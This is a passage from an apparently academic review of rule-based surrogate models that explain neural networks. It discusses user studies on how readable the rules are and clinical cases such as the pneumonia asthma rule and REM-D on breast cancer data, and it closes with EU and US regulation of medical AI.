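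The threshold in a single rule can mislead readers about what would change the answer, because other rules also vote. If the patient's temperature fell from 39.2 to 38.9, rule 1 would no longer hold but rule 2 still would, so the vote would be tied at one to one. With the heart rate unchanged, "no infection" wins only at 38.0 or below.

A reader who knows the subject can check each rule for mistakes. Bastani and colleagues did this with a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The program should act the same way wherever the cart stands, but the tree they extracted from it included conditions on the cart's position. They suspect that the program learned to use position as a substitute for speed because its training runs always began near the same spot. If so, it might fail if the cart started elsewhere. The reader also has to test suspicious cases on the original model, because a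 mistake may exist only in the surrogate.

Editing is the least convincing of these uses. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mention that experts could add their own rules, and changing a threshold takes seconds. But changing one rule can affect other cases when the rules vote or are applied in order. More importantly, editing a surrogate doesn't change the network. A hospital that corrects a rule must either use the rules instead of the network or retrain the network and extract new rules.

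### Trees, tables, lists and sets

The same logic can be easier or harder to follow depending on its format. Bastani and colleagues tested this with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. The students used a 31-node tree and a rule list, both extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, to answer questions about the forest. They did better with the tree, although it was much larger than the rule list.

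The students had particular trouble with the list's order. One question required them to see that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. A reader can follow one branch of a tree and ignore the rest, but with a list the reader has to work out which later rules such patients can never reach.

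Unordered rule sets avoid this problem. Lage, Chen and colleagues note in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) that people in an earlier experiment described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from such sets than from ordered lists. The participants, 47 students on a data mining course at Stanford University, read rules for diagnosing six diseases. The set had 12 rules averaging 3.2 terms, and the list had 11 rules averaging 8.5 terms when each rule's count includes the terms of all the rules above it. If the list's rules were about equally long, each had only about 1.4 terms of its own. The list was harder to use even though it probably had fewer than half as many terms in total.

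Order may not be the only reason, because the two models came from different algorithms and the list had no rule for two of the six diseases.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) tested decision tables, which arrange combinations of conditions in a grid, against other formats. According to Lage and colleagues, people working on a credit scoring task were more accurate with the tables and also preferred them.

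Layout may explain part of this advantage. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment in which 338 people read rules in different layouts. Some layouts gave each feature its own column, so that all conditions on temperature, for example, lined up vertically. Some also replaced symbols such as "> 39.0" with small graphics. Both changes made readers faster without making them less accurate, even though the number of rules and terms stayed the same. The columns helped much more than the graphics.

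### How length slows readers down

Lage and colleagues tested the effect of rule-set size directly, using rule sets they had written by hand to resemble learned ones. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The three tasks were to work out a suitable recommendation, check a given one, and decide whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed.

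The table shows how much longer people took to answer correctly when the rules were more complex. A concept here is a combination of conditions that appears in several rules.

| Change to the rule set | Extra time, foods | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
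| Each condition repeated once more | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added only eight or nine seconds. Both kinds of length had statistically significant effects in only one of the two settings, and repetition had no significant effect in either. A new concept added as much time as five or six new lines.

The result for named concepts is surprising because naming a combination of conditions shortens the rules that use it. But readers then have to find the definition and remember it. Methods such as *xDNN(ASP)*, which keep a surrogate small by storing chains of intermediate rules, could have the same problem. The result may not apply when many rules share a concept, since each named concept in the experiment appeared only twice after its definition.

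Questions about a changed fact were the hardest. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to work out a recommendation, and in the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high. By contrast, none of the changes in the table had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think people compensated for harder rules by taking more time, because they were told to put accuracy before speed.

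These figures describe people who could already use such rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Many of those who failed were probably rushing to collect their payment, but some may have found the rules too hard. The experiment also tested no rule sets longer than ten lines. CGXplain's rule sets are within that range, but ECLAIRE's are far longer. At one extra second per line, 396 rules would add more than six minutes to every answer, and few readers would keep going that long.

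### Short rules are not always more convincing

Some rule-learning researchers object to the assumption that shorter rules are better explanations. They focus on plausibility, meaning how willing a person is to accept a rule as an explanation. When they asked people to compare rules, they found no strong preference for shorter ones and, in some subjects, a weak preference for longer ones.

Consider these two rules:

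- IF temperature > 39.0 THEN infection
- IF temperature > 39.0 AND heart rate > 100 AND white cell count is high THEN infection

Adding a condition to a rule that predicts infection may make the rule seem more convincing, because it then describes a typical infection in more detail. The conjunction fallacy is the related mistake of judging a detailed description more probable than one part of it. The longer rule can never apply to more patients than the shorter one, but it may still be better if patients who meet all its conditions are more likely to have an infection. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether an extra condition improves a rule or only makes it sound better.

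This is consistent with the results on reading time, because extra terms take time to check whether or not they make a rule more convincing. The number of terms is therefore a reasonable measure of how much effort it takes to apply rules by hand, at least among rule sets with the same format. It is a poor measure of whether people will accept the rules, and rules that are easy to apply or that people accept can still be wrong.

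The objection matters most for methods that minimise size. CGXplain applies the same penalty to every term, whether it refers to something familiar or to an obscure laboratory value. It may therefore select one obscure term over two familiar ones that an expert would find easier to judge. Lage and colleagues also cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. Knowing that one set has five rules and another has eight is therefore of little help in predicting which one people will understand better.

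### Experiments with surrogates of networks

Unlike the experiments described so far, two others used surrogates of neural networks. In the first, researchers approximated a five-layer network that diagnosed depression from medical records. They randomly assigned 33 people to one of three kinds of surrogate, and each person answered five questions. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classified as healthy and, if not, what else had to be true.

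| Form of the surrogate | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Rules grouped by type of patient | 94.5% | 160 s |
| Unordered rule set | 89.2% | 231 s |
| Ordered list | 83.7% | 369 s |

The order of the formats fits the Stanford result, but the differences in accuracy are weak evidence. If each group had 11 people, each group gave 55 answers, and the best group got only six more right than the worst. The differences in time are larger.

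A further 11 people saw rules grouped by the features in the question. If a question concerned smoking and exercise, for example, the rules had separate headings for smokers who exercised, smokers who did not, and so on. These people answered 98.3% of questions correctly in an average of 78 seconds. So reorganising a surrogate for each question may help more than looking for one format that suits every question. But the experimenters chose the right grouping for each question, which users would normally have to do themselves.

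The second experiment used TREPAN to extract trees from two networks with one hidden layer each, one for loans and one for heart disease. A modified version of TREPAN also used an ontology, a formal description of how the concepts in a subject relate to each other. An ontology might record that a loan applicant is a kind of person. This version gave priority to features linked to general concepts, on the theory that people understand these more easily. The trees had up to 30 internal nodes, and 63 volunteers worked with them.

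| Task | Correct, ordinary TREPAN | Correct, with ontology | Time, ordinary TREPAN | Time, with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement about what affects the answer | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Say what a person could do to change the answer | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

The ontology helped with every task, although the two kinds of tree were similar in size. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of features matters as well as the number of conditions. The last task, which is close to what a rejected loan applicant would want to know, was again the hardest. People using the ordinary trees got only about half of the answers right.

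However, the ontology for loans contained no concepts for credit history or education, so the modified algorithm could not use these features. A loan network might well rely on an applicant's credit history, and readers of the easier tree would then not learn this, even though that tree agreed with the network almost as often as the ordinary tree did.

### Understanding the surrogate and understanding the network

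In both experiments, an answer counted as correct if it followed from the surrogate. A person can read a tree correctly and still be wrong about the network, because the tree disagrees with the network on some inputs.

Let $r$ be the share of cases in which a reader applies the surrogate correctly, and $f$ the surrogate's fidelity. With two classes, the reader predicts the network's answer either when both reader and surrogate are right about it or when their two errors cancel out. If these errors are independent, the share of correct predictions is

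$$r f + (1-r)(1-f)$$

The ordinary TREPAN trees had an average fidelity of about 91%, and people classified 87% of cases correctly with them, so people would predict the network's answer in about 80% of cases. The trees built with the ontology had a fidelity of 90.4%, and people classified 94% of cases correctly with them, which gives about 86%. On this estimate, the drop in reading errors more than made up for the loss of half a percentage point of fidelity. By the same formula, adding rules to gain one more point of fidelity can be a mistake if readers then make more errors.

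Bastani and colleagues compared the answers implied by their surrogates with the random forest's behaviour on the four of their five diabetes questions where this was possible. The tree gave the right answer to all four, and the rule list to three. Someone who read the list perfectly would therefore still have been wrong about the forest on one question.

### Understanding, trust and better decisions

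Understanding an explanation, trusting the model and making better decisions do not necessarily go together. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments that show this. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual. A computer gave them advice based on six hand-written rules rather than a neural network. One group saw rules such as "if the temperature were above 30 degrees, the advice would be a normal dose", another saw similar past situations, and a third saw the advice without an explanation.

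The first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice cases, they predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. The group that had seen rules was clearly better than either of the other groups at naming the decisive factor, but not significantly better at predicting the advice.

The rule group also rated its own understanding higher than the group without explanations did. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice ($r = -0.007$). Self-ratings alone may therefore not measure how well people understand a model.

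For the second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues recruited another 45 people and made a third of the advice wrong by giving the system incorrect thresholds for three factors. For instance, it recommended a lower dose only above 20 minutes of planned exercise, when the correct threshold was 17. During practice, participants learned after each case whether their decision had been correct, so those who saw rules could have noticed which thresholds were wrong.

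Participants given explanations did not make significantly better decisions than the group without them. Both rules and examples made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence is strong for examples but marginal for rules ($p = 0.049$). The analysis for rules also left out one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and van der Waa and colleagues report that this exclusion affected the result.

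If people follow advice more often without making more correct decisions, half of the additional advice they follow must be wrong. Suppose someone follows the system in six more of the 30 test cases but makes the same number of correct decisions. The advice must then be right in three of those six cases and wrong in the other three. Because the advice was wrong in only ten of the 30 cases and right in 20, the share of advice this person follows rises by 30 percentage points when the advice is wrong and by only 15 when it is right.

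These results do not show whether a complete rule set would help. Each explanation covered a single decision, so participants had to infer the system's rules from individual cases. Someone who could see all six rules at once would probably predict the advice better. Finding the wrong thresholds would still be difficult, because people would need to know the right ones. The six wrong recommendations during practice were spread across three thresholds, so participants had little to learn from.

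Explanations do not always make people follow advice more often. In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber asked 80 people to predict students' final grades and let them revise each prediction after seeing a model's advice. The explanations showed which characteristics mattered most, but did not use rules. Participants in every group improved their predictions, but those who saw explanations did not adopt the advice more than those who saw only a random forest's prediction. Neither did a fourth group, which received advice from an interpretable linear model. That comparison is less informative because the linear model was less accurate and the participants knew its average error.

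Greater trust is also not evidence of a good explanation, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with misleading rules showed. Yet studies often ask people only what they like or find useful. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, clinical users preferred decision trees to two other formats, but the paper cautions that this preference does not establish better understanding or more appropriate reliance. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* also relies on users' own judgements to compare plain rules with a chart and a weighted list of factors. Such ratings can help a designer choose a display, but they cannot show whether a reader would notice when the model is wrong.

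## Rule-based surrogates in clinical decisions

In the 1990s, a rule learner trained on hospital records produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Because of this rule, researchers distrusted a more accurate neural network and decided not to use it on patients. The case is a strong argument for reading rules before using a model, although the rule learner learned this rule from the records, not from the network. Surrogates extracted from medical networks have mostly been used in research, and there is little evidence that they improve clinical decisions.

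### The asthma rule

The pneumonia project aimed to identify patients who could safely recover at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. The methods included a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. For each model, they counted the deaths among the patients it rated most likely to survive. When a model selected about 30% of the patients this way, fewer than 1.5% of them had died. The models' error rates were all within 1% of each other.

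Every patient in the data had received hospital care. The low death rate therefore shows how the selected patients fared in hospital, but the project's goal was to learn how they would fare at home. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the predictions would need careful validation, preferably in randomized trials.

According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues), the asthma rule reflected how patients were treated. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) presents this as the doctors' probable explanation and adds that people with asthma may notice breathing problems sooner and seek help earlier.

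Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die at home. Among other patients, 11% die with ordinary hospital care and 13% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly learns that patients with asthma die less often (5% against 11%). For the decision about who can go home, the relevant figures are 20% and 13%, which point the other way. In symbols, the model estimates

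$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{usual care})$$

and the decision depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{care at home})$$

where $x$ stands for the patient's features. Testing the model on further patients from the same hospitals cannot reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care.

Whether the rule is a mistake depends on how it is used. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would be right to take the lower death rate into account.

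### What the rules revealed and what they missed

The networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression, because they were certain that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that pattern, for example by retraining without the asthma feature. But according to Caruana and colleagues, they worried more that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

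Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but there the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it.

The inference about the networks was reasonable but untested. The rule learner had learned from patient outcomes, so its rules were a model of the data rather than of the networks. To test the inference directly, the researchers could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in patients' records and checked whether the network's predicted risk fell. That test requires someone to suspect asthma first. A surrogate extracted from the network could have drawn attention to asthma without that suspicion, if its rules used the same features as the network.

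The rules also missed related problems. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used one of the project's datasets to train an additive model, which shows the effect of each feature as a curve. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana gives heart disease as another example, and notes that the old rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. He believes the network had learned these patterns too. A suspicious rule is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is safe, especially if the method penalises every rule and so leaves out patterns that affect few patients.

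Surrogates that are not made of rules can also reveal how a network treats a feature. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained networks on the same 14,199 patients and approximated them with additive models. In one experiment, the network received blood oxygen and breathing rate only as ranges defined by medical experts. They fitted the surrogate to the network's outputs using the original measurements, and its curves had steps at the limits of the experts' ranges. An asthma curve extracted in the same way would show whether such a network shares the flaw.

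Readers also need to know how a hospital recorded its data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, meaning that it was normal or not measured. A rule with the condition "heart rate ≤ 30" would therefore apply mostly to patients without a known heart problem, but a doctor would think it described patients in serious danger. Similarly, the additive model assigned a lower risk to patients with no recorded blood urea level. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tended not to order this test for patients who looked healthy.

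### REM on breast cancer data

Shams and colleagues applied REM-D to networks for the two METABRIC tasks, which are to tell ductal from lobular breast tumours and to predict whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors. Doctors use receptor status to decide whether a patient could benefit from hormone therapy.

| | Ductal or lobular | Oestrogen receptors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,694 | 1,980 |
| Genes | 1,004 | 1,000 |
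| Average fidelity | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| Average accuracy of the rules | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Median number of rules | 137 | 103 |
| Median terms per rule | 4.3 | 5.1 |

The receptor result is more convincing than the tumour-type result. In the receptor data, 1,506 patients have receptor-positive tumours and 474 have receptor-negative ones, so always predicting "positive" would be right 76% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the rules. For tumour type, always predicting the more common type would be right 91% of the time. Hemker and colleagues, who later used the same receptor data, describe about 24% of the patients as receptor-positive, but 24% is the receptor-negative share.

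Shams and colleagues consider rule sets of this size comprehensible to clinicians. That seems optimistic, since a set of 103 rules with about five terms each contains some 500 conditions, and the prediction depends on a vote among the rules. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* notes that clinicians and patients can struggle when several rules jointly support a prediction or the same variable appears in several rules. Both situations are common in REM-D's rule sets. Hemker and colleagues later needed only about six or seven rules for each task.

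The thresholds are also hard to interpret. Shams and colleagues rescaled each gene's activity to a range from 0 to 1 and concede that the absolute values may have no obvious biological meaning. They suggest checking whether the rules for a tumour type consistently require high or low activity of a gene.

### Do the rules agree with biology?

The gene that appeared most often in the tumour-type rules was CDH1, which codes for a protein that helps cells stick together. Earlier research had found CDH1 to be less active in lobular tumours, and the rules are consistent with this. Close to 80% of the lobular rules that include CDH1 set an upper limit on its activity, and all of the ductal rules that include it set a lower limit.

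This is a useful check, but researchers already knew that CDH1 and three other genes differed between the two tumour types, which is why Shams and colleagues had added them to the network's inputs. The network's predictions still might not have depended on CDH1, so the gene's frequent appearance in the rules is some evidence that the network and the rules reflect a real difference.

The percentages are also less impressive than they look, because REM-D's substitution step can copy a single condition on CDH1 into dozens of rules. Eighty rules with the same copied condition are much weaker evidence than 80 separate findings.

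AURKA, FOXM1 and HYOU1, which were not among the four additions, showed a similar pattern. All ductal rules that include them set lower limits, and between 95% and 100% of the lobular rules set upper limits. Shams and colleagues entered the 50 most frequent genes from the ductal rules into a program that identifies shared biological functions. The main themes were the cell cycle and the maintenance of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. These themes may partly reflect the choice of inputs, since 1,000 of the 1,004 genes came from a list of suspected breast cancer genes.

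More recent work on METABRIC found rules that also make biological sense. *BIRDNet* (2026) presents a network built from logical rules about pairs of genes, so the network needs no surrogate. One of its rules for luminal A tumours, which tend to grow slowly, is that AURKA activity is low when UBE2C activity is low. Both genes are related to cell growth. But the network's AUC was at most 0.015 higher than that of a shuffled control, and the difference shrank to 0.002 when the researchers selected the genes without using the tumour classes. Biologically sensible rules may therefore contribute little to a model's accuracy.

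### Adding medical knowledge to the rules

Shams and colleagues propose that clinicians name features they consider important, so that rules with these features move up the list. A rule's basic score rises with the number of patients it classifies correctly and falls with its length. A preferred feature in position $i$ of the clinician's list, counting from zero, then adds

$$\frac{x}{i+2}$$

to the score, where $x$ sets the strength of the preference. With $x = 5$, the first feature adds 2.5 points and the second about 1.7.

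To demonstrate this, they picked four genes at random and treated them as an expert's choice, giving each the full 2.5 points. For three of the four, more rules containing the gene moved into the top 70% of the list. This unsurprising result shows that the formula works as intended. It doesn't show whether a real expert's preferences would produce better or clearer rules, because no clinician took part.

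The ranking could even hide the rules that most need attention. A doctor in the pneumonia project would probably have named features such as age and breathing rate as important, and the asthma rule, which was the one worth reading, would then have moved down the list.

They also combined the network's receptor rules with rules from a decision tree that used 13 clinical variables. The tree classified 81% of patients correctly, only five percentage points more than always predicting "positive" would. Adding its rules to the network's raised accuracy slightly, but the combined set no longer approximates the network, because its predictions also depend on votes from the tree's rules.

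A more serious problem is that the clinical variables include the patient's hormone therapy, which doctors prescribe largely because a tumour has oestrogen receptors. A rule that infers receptors from the therapy can be accurate on old records, but it is useless to a doctor who has not yet chosen the treatment. As with asthma, the data reflect earlier medical decisions, and a readable rule makes this easier to notice.

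Another proposal, from Shams and colleagues, is to connect extracted rules with medical guidelines. In their hypothetical case, the extracted rules predict a patient's unknown receptor status, and formal rules from a cancer staging manual use the prediction to determine the stage. At the reported accuracy, the staging rules would use the wrong receptor status for about 8 in 100 patients, and the guideline's authority could make that error harder to spot.

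They also suggest that clinicians could change a feature, such as a patient's body mass index, to see whether losing weight would improve the predicted outcome. The pneumonia case shows the danger of reading predictions this way, since a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma does not mean that developing asthma would protect anyone.

### Other medical uses

The closest thing to a prospective test is a study of breast cancer survival. Lisboa, Etchells and colleagues (2008), in *Time-to-event analysis with artificial neural networks*, trained a network on 1,156 patients recruited by a hospital in Lyon between 1996 and 2000. They tested it on 1,379 patients recruited there from 2001 to 2004, which is a harder test than a random split because treatments and patients can change over time. They also extracted rules for three risk groups and report that the rules kept much of the network's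 ability to separate patients by risk. But the study did not examine whether using the rules improved doctors' decisions.

Their extraction method starts from a patient and changes one feature at a time, querying the network at each step. The limits at which the network's answer changes become a rule. For the small example network, which answers "infection" when twice the temperature plus a tenth of the heart rate exceeds 88, take the patient with a temperature of 39.2 and a heart rate of 110:

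- With the heart rate fixed at 110, the answer stays "infection" as long as the temperature is above 38.5.
- With the temperature fixed at 39.2, it stays "infection" as long as the heart rate is above 96.

The resulting rule is "IF temperature > 38.5 AND heart rate > 96 THEN infection". It is wrong for a patient with a temperature of 38.6 and a heart rate of 97, because the sum is only 86.9. Lisboa and colleagues therefore check each rule against the data and discard those that perform poorly.

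Extracted rules can also appear to predict an outcome that the model was not trained to predict. In *Detection of Lower Albuminuria Levels and Early Development of Diabetic Kidney Disease*, Hayashi (2019) trained a network on data from 942 people with diabetes and 524 with prediabetes. The network selected the relevant features, and C4.5 built rules from them. The resulting 15 rules were right for 77.6% of test cases, compared with 64.3% for always answering "diabetes". From the rules' thresholds, Hayashi derived two limits for albumin in urine that are meant to help detect early kidney disease. But the model was trained to separate diabetes from prediabetes, so showing that the limits predict kidney disease would require following patients over time.

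*Enhanced machine learning and hybrid ensemble approaches for Coronary Heart Disease prediction* uses a surrogate tree to approximate a combination of several models. The tree splits first on physical activity, which the paper presents as the most influential factor. The paper also states that the tree enhances clinicians' trust. However, people with heart disease may exercise less because they are ill, so the first split may partly reflect a result of the disease.

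The labels in medical data can also record what doctors did. *Predicting need for heart failure advanced therapies* (Zhang, Aaronson and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that started with four rules drawn from cardiologists and the medical literature. One rule recommends referral when the heart's pumping capacity and the blood pressure are low. Training on data from 300 patients then adjusted the rules, and the network reached an AUC of 0.747. Its positive cases were patients who had received a heart transplant or a mechanical pump, so it learned to identify the patients doctors had treated, who may not be the same patients who would have benefited. The researchers call for a prospective study of the risk factors the network identified.

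Surrogates remain rare in medical imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 305 studies, found only five that used surrogates or similar simplifications. It describes most of this work as conceptual or proof-of-concept and cites concerns about fidelity and reproducibility. In *The Right Direction Needed to Develop White-Box Deep Learning* (2019), Hayashi argues that converting deep networks into large trees does not make them interpretable to radiologists, pathologists or ophthalmologists.

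Studies that do involve clinicians often ask only for their opinions. In *Interpretable Clinical Decision-Making Application for Etiological Diagnosis of Ventricular Tachycardia* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), ten cardiologists and five medical informatics experts rated explanations for a model that diagnoses the causes of a dangerous heart rhythm. They preferred SHAP and decision trees. The trees displayed rules from clinical guidelines and expert consensus, so this preference may not extend to trees extracted from a model.

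### Can a rule vouch for a single decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot assure a doctor that a model's decision about a particular patient is correct. They held that explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model's general behaviour, but that confidence in using the model should come from thorough validation.

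The objection mainly concerned methods such as heat maps, but it also applies to surrogates, because the rules and the network can give the same wrong answer.

REM's receptor results show how often this could happen. Replacing the network with the rules cost just over three percentage points of accuracy, so assume that the network was right for 95.3% of patients and the rules for 92.1%. Together with a fidelity of 92.6%, this gives the following numbers for 1,000 patients:

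| | Patients | Network wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and network agree | 926 | 26 | 2.8% |
| Rules and network disagree | 74 | 21 | 28% |

More than half of the network's errors would thus come with a rule that supports them. A doctor who treated the rule as confirmation would be misled in these cases. But the network is about ten times as likely to be wrong when the two models disagree as when they agree, so disagreement could be a useful signal to examine a patient more closely. A second network might give the same warning, and an experiment would be needed to test whether rules do it better.

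The pneumonia case is a counterargument to the call for validation. The network had passed a test on thousands of patients, and its accuracy did not reveal the asthma problem. A trial that sent home the patients it rated low-risk might have revealed the problem, but only by harming patients with asthma. Reading a rule revealed it without harming anyone. The case therefore supports using rules to examine a model before a trial, but not to justify individual decisions. Using rules for examination is compatible with what Ghassemi and colleagues say about auditing.

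Replacing the network with a readable model, as Rudin and Caruana et al. recommend, can still lead to wrong decisions. The logistic regression in the pneumonia project was readable, but it would have underestimated the risk for patients with asthma until someone changed its weight for asthma.

### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray.

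The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat-map explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the heat maps helped clinicians notice the bias.

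A rule such as "IF age ≥ 80 THEN pneumonia" would describe this bias much more clearly than a heat map. The experiment did not include rules, so it cannot show whether clinicians would have used one to reject the advice.

Simple explanations can also make wrong advice more harmful. Jacobs and colleagues (Translational Psychiatry, 2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. A model's recommendations did not significantly improve their choices, and wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations led to worse choices than the clinicians made on their own. Short rules might have a similar effect, since a doctor can understand a rule immediately without being able to tell whether it is right for the patient.

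### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies medical software as high-risk if an outside body must assess it as a medical device. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users such as hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, including by disregarding its output. Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

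A surrogate could help a developer meet these requirements if the documentation also stated its fidelity and the patient groups for which it is unreliable. Presenting the rules as the network's own reasoning would make the output harder to interpret correctly.

Article 86 goes further and gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to a list of uses that includes the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general. A surrogate is a risky basis for such an explanation because, if it relies on different features than the network does, the patient may receive a clear but false account of which features mattered.

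In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from certain diagnostic devices, so a network that analyses X-rays would not qualify even if it came with a good explanation. Software outside the exemption can still be used in patient care, but the Food and Drug Administration may regulate it as a device.

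For software that could qualify, an approximate surrogate fits the condition poorly because the law refers to the basis for the recommendation, and a surrogate's rule may differ from the basis the network used. A hospital could avoid this problem by using the extracted rules instead of the network. Doctors could then review the actual basis for each recommendation, but the hospital would have to accept the rules' lower accuracy and validate them as a separate model.
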